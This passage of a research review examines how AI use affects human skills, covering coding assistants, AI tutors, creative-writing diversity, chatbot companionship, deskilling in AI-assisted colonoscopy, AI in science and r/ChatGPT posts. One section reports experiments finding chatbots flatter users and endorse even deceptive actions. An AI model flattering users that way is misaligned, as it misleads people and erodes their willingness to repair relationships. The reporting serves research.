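Engineers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. This suggests that AI help need not prevent learning, but because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for explanations may have already been more curious or more experienced. The highest average also comes from only two people. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group to ask for them.

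A plausible reason for the loss, based on the recordings, is that engineers who used the assistant ran into fewer errors. The typical user of the assistant ran into one, while the typical engineer without it ran into three. Fixing some of these errors required an understanding of how Trio worked, so engineers who met more of them had more practice at what the quiz tested. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the scores.

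Shen and Tamkin had suspected that the assistant would impair learning, but they were surprised that it did not save a significant amount of time. Some engineers spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. These engineers were learning something new, unlike the experienced developers in METR's trial of coding speed, so their times are a poor guide to familiar work.

### Failing to learn, forgetting and giving up

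The pupils and engineers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had, so neither experiment measured deskilling in the strict sense. Evidence that skilled people lose ability comes mostly from studies without random assignment, such as the study of Polish endoscopists. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* also describes accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

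The distinction affects what an employer can do. An experienced worker can maintain a skill by practising. Bastani and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator responded to overreliance on autopilot by advising pilots to use it less. A beginner who never learned the skill needs training, which costs more and requires a teacher who still has the skill.

People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance at first, but once it was removed, people did worse than those who had not had it and were more likely to give up. Adults are unlikely to forget how to read or reason during an experiment, so lower effort probably explains at least part of the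 drop. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers and deprives them of the experience of working through difficulty. If so, the effect might fade as people get used to working alone again, or it might grow with years of use, and a test soon after the help ends cannot show which.

### Better stories that are more alike

Some losses don't show up even when a researcher tests every user, because no individual has lost anything. Language models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, which could make their users' writing more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600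 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

Readers rated stories from writers who could use AI higher than stories from people who wrote alone. Ratings for novelty were 5.4% higher with one AI idea and 8.1% higher with five. Ratings for usefulness, which covered how well a story suited its audience and whether a publisher might develop it into a book, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. The writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

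Doshi and Hauser then compared the stories with one another. They used a program that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions, which researchers measure with the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = 100 × (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* is the embedding of one story and *b* is the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the arrows these lists represent. A score of 100 means the two arrows point in exactly the same direction.

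Access to one idea raised the average similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on a 100-point scale, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone. The stories were also more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed close to the idea they had received.

Each writer in this experiment had good reason to accept the help and could not tell from the finished story that it resembled the others. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. The experiment does not establish that literature will become uniform, because all the ideas came from one model and the stories were only eight sentences long. Professional writers have more room to depart from a suggestion.

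In a later experiment, *When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024), 61 college students worked on creative tasks over a week, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT did better while they had it, but returned to their original level without it. Their ideas remained more alike, even in a follow-up after 30 days. This is a worse result than Doshi and Hauser's because the similarity outlasted the benefit, but it comes from a small group of students.

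*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that stories combined an average of 3.45 genres when people wrote without AI and 4.07 when AI did most of the creative work. This comparison is not randomised, because people wrote the unaided stories on the first day of the experiment, before the researchers assigned them to different ways of working. As AI did more of the work, people also drew less on personal experience and wrote more fantasy, crime and science fiction. Each story can therefore mix more genres while the whole collection becomes more predictable. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* summarises other research in which AI help increased the number of ideas but left their collective diversity unchanged or reduced it.

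### Chatbots as company and as counsel

People also talk to chatbots about their feelings, where the possible loss is harder to define than a wrong answer in an exam. Earlier research had found that even short-term use could make people less lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI tested longer use with 981 people. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

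The assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no clear overall difference. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. News reports concentrated on this result, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how four weeks of use compares with none.

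The lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. About 327 people used each of the three ways of talking. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, slightly more than the Turkish pupils' loss, and would often miss smaller ones. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start makes the comparison more sensitive, but it could still miss a harm confined to a few people. If 2% of users became lonelier by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations.

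An accompanying analysis by OpenAI suggests that any harm might well be concentrated in this way. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to detect emotional content in more than three million conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most conversations contained little emotional content, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. This analysis describes ordinary use better than the trial does, but it cannot show whether the chatbot caused those users' emotional state.

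Experiments provide clearer evidence against flattery by chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering or a more critical answer. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

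Flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Willingness to repair fell by roughly a quarter in the imagined conflicts and by roughly a tenth in the real ones. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, since people know a lot about their own conflicts and a single answer can change their view only so much. The experiments measured what people said they would do just after reading or chatting, not whether anyone apologised.

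Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges its product by satisfaction and return visits would therefore see the harm as an improvement. It could train the model to flatter less, but those measures would give it a reason not to, at least in the short run.

### Tutors that improve unaided results

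An experiment with the same design found that AI help improved learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a randomised study of 274 people who practised mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Their gains were larger than those from help written by human tutors, but the difference could have been due to chance. The help consisted of worked solutions, so seeing an answer does not in itself prevent learning.

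*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) set AI a harder test by comparing an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard, where students solved problems in groups with an instructor's help. Each of the 194 students learned one topic with the tutor at home and another in class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, and usually took less time. Like GPT Tutor, this tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions and led students through a problem one step at a time.

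A 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi involved 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Human tutors checked an AI model's messages before pupils saw them, and approved most with little or no change. Pupils who received this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports a similar result for disadvantaged students, whose AI mentor could discuss strategy and ask them to reflect but could not give answers.

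These results do not contradict the Turkish trial, because the control groups and the programs differed. AI help easily beats no help, while GPT Tutor was compared with a textbook and notes that pupils already knew how to use. The programs that did well gave students a reason to think about each step, whereas GPT Base would do the exercise for them. Educators had also built or supervised the successful programs, so the results are evidence that AI can teach well, but not that students left alone with a general chatbot will use it to learn.

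### The limits of these trials

Random assignment lets these researchers attribute a clear difference in results to the tool, which they could not do with most other evidence about AI and people. But the conclusion applies only to the tool, the people and the length of use they studied.

Most of the trials were short. The engineers took their quiz within about an hour of first seeing Trio, and the Turkish pupils sat each exam immediately after practising. A review of classroom evidence by Microsoft (2025) found few large studies, few in schools and no long-term data. Nobody can tell from an hour's learning whether a junior engineer who uses an assistant for three years will become a worse senior engineer. She might forget more each month, or she might discover for herself that she learns more by asking for explanations.

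The participants were not typical users either. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment service, where they could check screen recordings. As a result, the final results came from people who were willing to be recorded and able to work without AI when told to. People who cannot stop using AI for an hour in a paid experiment may be the ones whose skills it affects most.

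Models also change faster than researchers publish. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish school's exercises wrong, and newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Better answers would raise practice scores but might not prevent the loss in the exam, because the evidence suggested that it came from students copying answers rather than from the model's errors. Shen and Tamkin did not test programs that carry out whole coding tasks by themselves, but they reasonably expect these to impair learning more than their chat assistant did, since the user has less to do.

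*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in effect between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 or between shorter and longer trials. This gives some support for applying old results to new models, but the comparison covered only those two versions, and the studies may have been too few or too varied to detect a difference.

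Trials also cover few people, usually while everyone around them carries on as before. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but not at the scale of everyday AI use, while companies' usage records cover that scale but do not measure learning. An experiment in fifty classes cannot show what would happen if every pupil in a country had the same program, teachers changed the homework in response, and employers stopped trusting grades.

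Finally, a trial reveals only the effects someone thought to measure. If Doshi and Hauser had collected only readers' ratings, they would have correctly reported that AI makes stories better. If the Turkish school had tested the two programs on its own and looked only at practice scores, it would have concluded that both were better than a textbook, and might have bought GPT Base if it was cheaper.

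## Observation in clinics: AI-assisted colonoscopy

The best-known evidence on whether experts lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors were recording their detection rates before they began using AI.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained in the procedure) passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects its lining on a screen. She looks mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer over several years, and removing them prevents the cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, so finding five in one patient counts the same as finding one.

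Missed adenomas can become interval cancers, which appear after a colonoscopy that found no cancer and before the next one is due. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* cites a Polish study in which patients whose endoscopists had adenoma detection rates below 11% had about 11 times the risk of interval cancer as those whose endoscopists had rates of 20% or more. That estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 87 times. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* describes a larger study in which the risk was 3% lower for each extra percentage point in the detection rate. European guidelines now set a minimum rate of 25%, and American ones 35%.

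### Detection with the AI switched on

The AI program analyses the camera's picture during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth such as an adenoma). Most randomised trials have found that it helps. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, gives combined detection rates of 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients to compare products. It found that ENDO-AID, the system used in the Polish clinics discussed below, raised the rate by 26% (plausible range 14% to 40%). There are exceptions, such as a trial at expert centres that found no significant gain among patients with an inherited high risk of bowel cancer (GI & Hepatology News, *AI assistance does not improve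 adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*).

Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026) write in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that studies of routine practice had generally found no benefit from AI-assisted colonoscopy. They therefore gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected hospitals and clinics for American veterans and compared them with 97 that had none. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. This means the device added about 4.9 percentage points.

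Many of the extra adenomas are tiny and might never have become dangerous. Doctors using AI also remove more harmless growths, 39% more of one common type according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes an analysis of American health records that found about half the rate of interval cancer in the AI era. HMP Global Learning Network gives the rates as 0.11% and 0.21% between 6 and 36 months after the examination. But the analysis compared recent patients with earlier ones, and colonoscopy may have improved in other ways. The records also probably miss most advanced adenomas, since they show them in fewer than 0.2% of patients, while the Polish clinics found about six per 100 colonoscopies.

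### The fall in unaided detection

All these studies examined what doctors find with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to the same doctors' work when the AI is off. Four Polish centres had introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a trial called ACCEPT. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers used past records to compare unaided procedures in the three months before the system arrived with unaided procedures in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

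The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Across 1,443 unaided procedures, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and only four of the endoscopists improved. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

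A six-point fall in the detection rate would lead to about 20% more interval cancers if it raised the risk as much as a six-point difference between doctors seems to. But that estimate comes from comparing more careful doctors with less careful ones, and it may not hold when one doctor's rate changes. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). These adenomas matter most, but the study was too small to rule out a large change in either direction.

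When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). This was higher than their unaided rate in the later period but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI, although both differences could be due to chance. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the paper "indicates that AI still spots more cancers overall", but only the first comparison is consistent with that.

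The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had warned of such a loss in its 2019 guidelines, two years before the Polish centres installed the system, and Bainbridge had described the general mechanism in 1983. When Budzyń and colleagues searched the medical literature up to November 2024, they found several warnings but no study that had measured the effect. In a 2026 survey cited by Scientific American, 77% of American physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

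### Other explanations for the fall

The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. More of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised detection, but their median age was 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, so these differences do not explain the fall, but others might. The clinics did not record why more than a third of the patients had come. In January 2022, Poland also suspended its national screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the clinics did not record.

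Rosenbluth suggests in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors may have been overworked, since they did about twice as many colonoscopies in the later period and may have paid less attention to each. The count rose from 795 to 1,382, but it covers only diagnostic procedures. The doctors had stopped doing screening colonoscopies for the national programme, so their total workload may have grown much less. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* offers a little more evidence against this explanation. At a Montreal hospital, unaided detection was about the same in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day (39.4%) as in later ones (40.9%). With AI, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%, perhaps because doctors tire of the alerts. The study compared earlier and later procedures on the same day, though, so it doesn't test the effect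 of a busy winter.

Detection might also have fallen that winter without any AI, because of the season or some wider trend. The Polish study had no comparison group of hospitals without the device to test this. The American veterans' study did, and detection in those hospitals fell by only 0.7 points.

The date determined whether the system was on, so doctors are unlikely to have distorted the results by saving the AI for difficult patients. The later patients examined with and without AI are therefore fairly comparable with each other, but not necessarily with those examined before AI was introduced.

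The low detection rate with AI is the most puzzling result. If ENDO-AID raises detection by 26%, doctors who had lost no skill and were examining similar patients should have reached about 36% with it, but the doctors in the study reached 25.3%. The study's figures fit two explanations. The doctors may have been inspecting the bowel so much less thoroughly that AI could not make up for it, since the program can mark only what the camera shows. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case 22.4% could be what a fully skilled doctor would find in them without AI, and the rise to 25.3% could be the ordinary benefit of AI.

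### Lost skill or less attention

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over almost three decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. If the doctors had only become less attentive, they might recover quickly once they knew that AI would not prompt them, whereas lost skill would probably take longer to regain.

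Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on something else, such as exposing more of the bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else, so it gives no evidence that they had redirected their attention usefully.

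In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for boxes instead of polyps and never develop a systematic way of searching. They also note that the study's detection rate left out serrated lesions, flat growths that can lead to cancer and are harder to see. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss might be larger for these lesions. They describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

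They also argue that trials can exaggerate the benefit of AI. In many trials, the same doctors examine patients with and without it. If using AI makes these doctors worse at working without it, the unaided group does worse than it would have done before AI, which makes the benefit look larger. This is a fair criticism of those trials, but it cannot account for the whole benefit. In the veterans' study, the comparison hospitals had no device that could have weakened their doctors' skills, and detection still rose by about 4.9 points more in the hospitals that had one.

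### Studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 aided procedures with 2,356 unaided ones on similar patients. They tracked detection with a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than a reference rate and falls when they find them less often. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI improved even in their unaided procedures, but those who had started below 25% showed no significant change in theirs.

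An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists and may help them learn. The evidence for learning is weak, because the study had no group that never used AI and doctors might have improved over three years of practice anyway. The editorial notes that some of the system's developers were on the research team. It also contrasts the result with the Polish one, which it wrongly describes as a fall mainly among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

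In the Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew the more worrying conclusion that the boxes might be directing doctors' attention to trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports 16 cancers with AI and 31 without. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook one that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. The two groups of patients more likely differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

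*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas.

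| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. For the experienced group, the odds in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is compatible with a loss of about five percentage points.

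Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Their measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which AI helps most to find and which an inattentive doctor may be most likely to miss.

There is even less evidence on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six endoscopists. There is hardly any comparable evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and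 colleagues.

### When patients gain overall

As with the Turkish pupils, the gain with AI can outweigh the loss without it if doctors have it often enough. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI, *a* the rate with it, and *u* the unaided rate after doctors have become used to it. If doctors use AI in a share *s* of procedures, their average rate is *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*u*. As long as *a* is higher than *u*, this average exceeds *b* when

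*s* > (*b* − *u*)/(*a* − *u*)

With the Polish rates, the right-hand side is 6.0/2.9, or about 2.1. Doctors would have to use AI in more than twice as many procedures as they perform, which is impossible. They used it in 53% of the later procedures, and their combined rate was 24.0%, compared with 28.4% before.

The trial results are more favourable, but the trials did not measure how much worse doctors became without AI. For that figure, the table uses the six-point loss found in Poland.

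| Case | *b* | *a* | *u* | Share of aided procedures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | No share is enough |
| Trials, if doctors lose nothing | 36.7 | 44.7 | 36.7 | Any |
| Trials, if doctors lose 6 points | 36.7 | 44.7 | 30.7 | 43% |
| Trials, if the unaided group had already lost 6 points | 42.7 | 44.7 | 36.7 | 75% |
| US veterans' study, if doctors lose 6 points | 50.7 | 54.9 | 44.7 | 59% |

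A hospital that uses AI in nine out of ten colonoscopies would therefore see a net gain in detection in every case except the Polish one. But the Polish result depends on treating 28.4% as the rate the later patients would have had without AI. If those patients had fewer adenomas and the doctors had lost no skill, *b* would be 22.4%, and any use of AI would have helped. The calculation also counts every patient with an adenoma equally, although a tiny adenoma is much less dangerous than an advanced one.

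The share may soon be close to 100% in some places. The American veterans' health service has bought devices for all its facilities, partly because of its own study. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine whom Rosenbluth interviewed, questions whether the loss of skill matters, since the stethoscope also made older skills obsolete. The London gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI differs from a stethoscope because it needs long-term human supervision. A program may perform worse as conditions change after its training. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas herself would find it harder to notice when the program starts missing them. The break-even calculation does not include this risk.

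### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to assign doctors or whole clinics to AI at random, keep a comparison group that never uses it, and test everyone with the AI off. Dominitz and colleagues had the comparison group but no record of whether the device was on during each procedure, so they could not measure unaided detection. Now that every facility has the device, the veterans' service no longer has an unexposed group. ACCEPT assigns patients at random, but the doctors who examine patients without AI use it on other days. It can therefore show whether AI helps doctors who are already used to it, but not whether patients are better off than they were before AI.

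A trial of manageable size could detect a change in the detection rate. It would need about 820 unaided procedures in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about 3,400 if the fall were only three points. In practice it would need more, because procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results. A trial of cancer rates would need about 170,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction from the 0.21% rate in the American records. Longer follow-up would reduce that number because more cancers would appear, but hospitals would have long since replaced the AI systems being tested.

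Hospitals can watch for a loss without waiting for such a trial. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals report detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. These steps would reveal a decline and help prevent one. Patients examined during this practice might lose some of the benefit of AI. Hospitals could avoid this by testing doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas, which would also give every doctor the same patients, but recordings would not test how thoroughly a doctor moves the camera.

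## Records of use at scale

Testing doctors individually can show whether they have lost skill, but some effects of AI appear only across a large group. If a thousand scientists each pick the topic that best suits a new tool, every choice may be sensible and whole subjects may still go unstudied. Researchers can detect such effects only in records that cover many people, such as databases of papers, forum posts, companies' usage logs and payrolls. These records describe ordinary life and are large enough to reveal small changes. But studies of them are observational, and if AI users differed from everyone else to begin with, a larger sample makes the comparison more precise without removing that bias.

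### More papers, closer together

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

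They found the papers that used AI by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, to recognise them from titles and abstracts. The first training examples came from eight well-known AI journals and conferences. The model picked out other journals that mostly published AI work, and these supplied better examples for a second round of training. The retrained model classed 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

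Twelve experts labeled a sample of 1,320 papers, three to each paper, and agreed almost completely. Against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model flagged. The model wrongly flagged a geoscience paper that described uncertainty as "deep", a word that usually signals deep learning. The method also misses scientists who use AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract, which is probably common with chatbots.

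Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

The main rival explanation is that productive scientists are more likely to use AI in the first place. Part of the gap could also come from how AI users were counted. Hao and colleagues classed scientists as AI users if they had published AI papers, so scientists who published more had more chances to qualify. Suppose AI has no effect and every paper has a 0.75% chance of involving it. A scientist with 2 papers has a 1.5% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 40 papers has a 26% chance. In a population with equal numbers of both, the AI users would average about 38 papers and everyone else about 18. The advantage remained when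 Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which partly answers this objection, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

To measure the range of topics, they turned each title and abstract into an embedding, as Doshi and Hauser did with stories, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, calculated their average position *c*, and measured the distance from *c* to the farthest paper:

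knowledge extent = max |*p*ᵢ − *c*|

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They did the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the whole comparison 1,000 times. The samples had to be the same size because a larger one would contain more unusual papers.

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. The figure is a difference in distance, so it does not mean that scientists abandoned 4.63% of their topics. A single outlying paper determines each measurement of extent, but the AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which uses every paper in a sample.

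Two objections make it less certain that science as a whole has narrowed. First, the embeddings come from titles and abstracts, where shared terms such as "neural network" may place AI papers closer together whatever their subject. A fairer test would compare them with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy. Second, a narrow group of AI papers reduces the range of all science only if it replaces work on other topics rather than adding to it.

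Hao and colleagues also took the papers that cite a given earlier paper and calculated the share of pairs in which one cites the other. This share was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI. They interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. But their other findings suggest more innocent explanations. The papers that cited an AI paper covered a range of subjects 3.46% wider than usual, and a chemist and a radiologist who use the same program may have no reason to cite each other. Citations to AI papers also rise and fall faster, so more of the citing papers may appear at about the same time, too early to cite one another.

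Data availability seems to explain where the AI papers cluster. AI use was greater in areas with plenty of data, and had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. This is a plausible cause of narrowing in research topics, since scientists whose tools need data have good reason to work where it is plentiful. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce, would then receive less attention. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which AI makes it easier to search near existing knowledge but may discourage more distant searches, and concludes that theory alone cannot determine the net effect on scientific creativity.

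At least one member of the team, the sociologist James Evans, had reason to expect such a result. In 2008, he reported that as journals moved online, scientists cited a narrower range of articles even though they had access to more. If AI has a similar effect, funders could counteract it by paying for new data in neglected areas, and scientists could keep using a helpful tool.

The study mainly covers technology that predates chatbots. Its results for papers from 2023 onwards, the chatbot period, are consistent with the earlier ones but preliminary. It also found that teams using AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists, with an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in teams not using AI. The difference in established scientists was smaller, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Junior scientists who used AI advanced faster, but a field with fewer junior places may train fewer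 people overall.

### Talk of attachment on a ChatGPT forum

People often describe a new product online within days, years before papers about it appear in a database. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on the main ChatGPT forum of the discussion site Reddit. The posts covered the three years from December 2022.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of program OpenAI's researchers had used to find the toxic persona feature, to identify 128 recurring themes without deciding in advance what to look for. They removed themes that were too general, too rare or about matters such as image generation, and then had another language model label each post. Finally, they tracked the share of posts on each theme and looked for changes of direction around twelve major product releases.

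Many subjects became less common as ChatGPT became familiar, including basic questions about how to use it and speculation about its future. Others became more common, including advanced uses, medical conditions, privacy concerns and several kinds of emotional involvement with ChatGPT. The researchers concentrated on two of the emotional themes. The share of posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and the share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

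A rising share does not always mean more posts on a subject. If 7 posts in 1,000 are about therapy and 700 of the others disappear, the share rises from 0.7% to 2.3% without any new posts about therapy. Dai and colleagues considered a related problem and found that changes in the total number of posts did not match the trends, which makes it less likely that the share rose only because other posts disappeared. The evidence for a link with GPT-4o is weaker. Their method allowed a trend to change direction only on a release date, so it would have assigned a change with some other cause to whichever release fitted best. OpenAI had also begun to give ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in April 2024. The researchers make no formal claim about cause.

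Forum users are not typical either, as they are disproportionately young, male and educated. They also write about what seems worth telling others, which may differ from what they do most. But their strong feelings are useful evidence. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts in about a week contained one of three common complaints, and at least 30.5% of these involved an emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's economists had estimated that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues. The losses that mattered most to users were therefore much easier to see in their complaints than in how often they used ChatGPT for company.

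### Whether the warning came early

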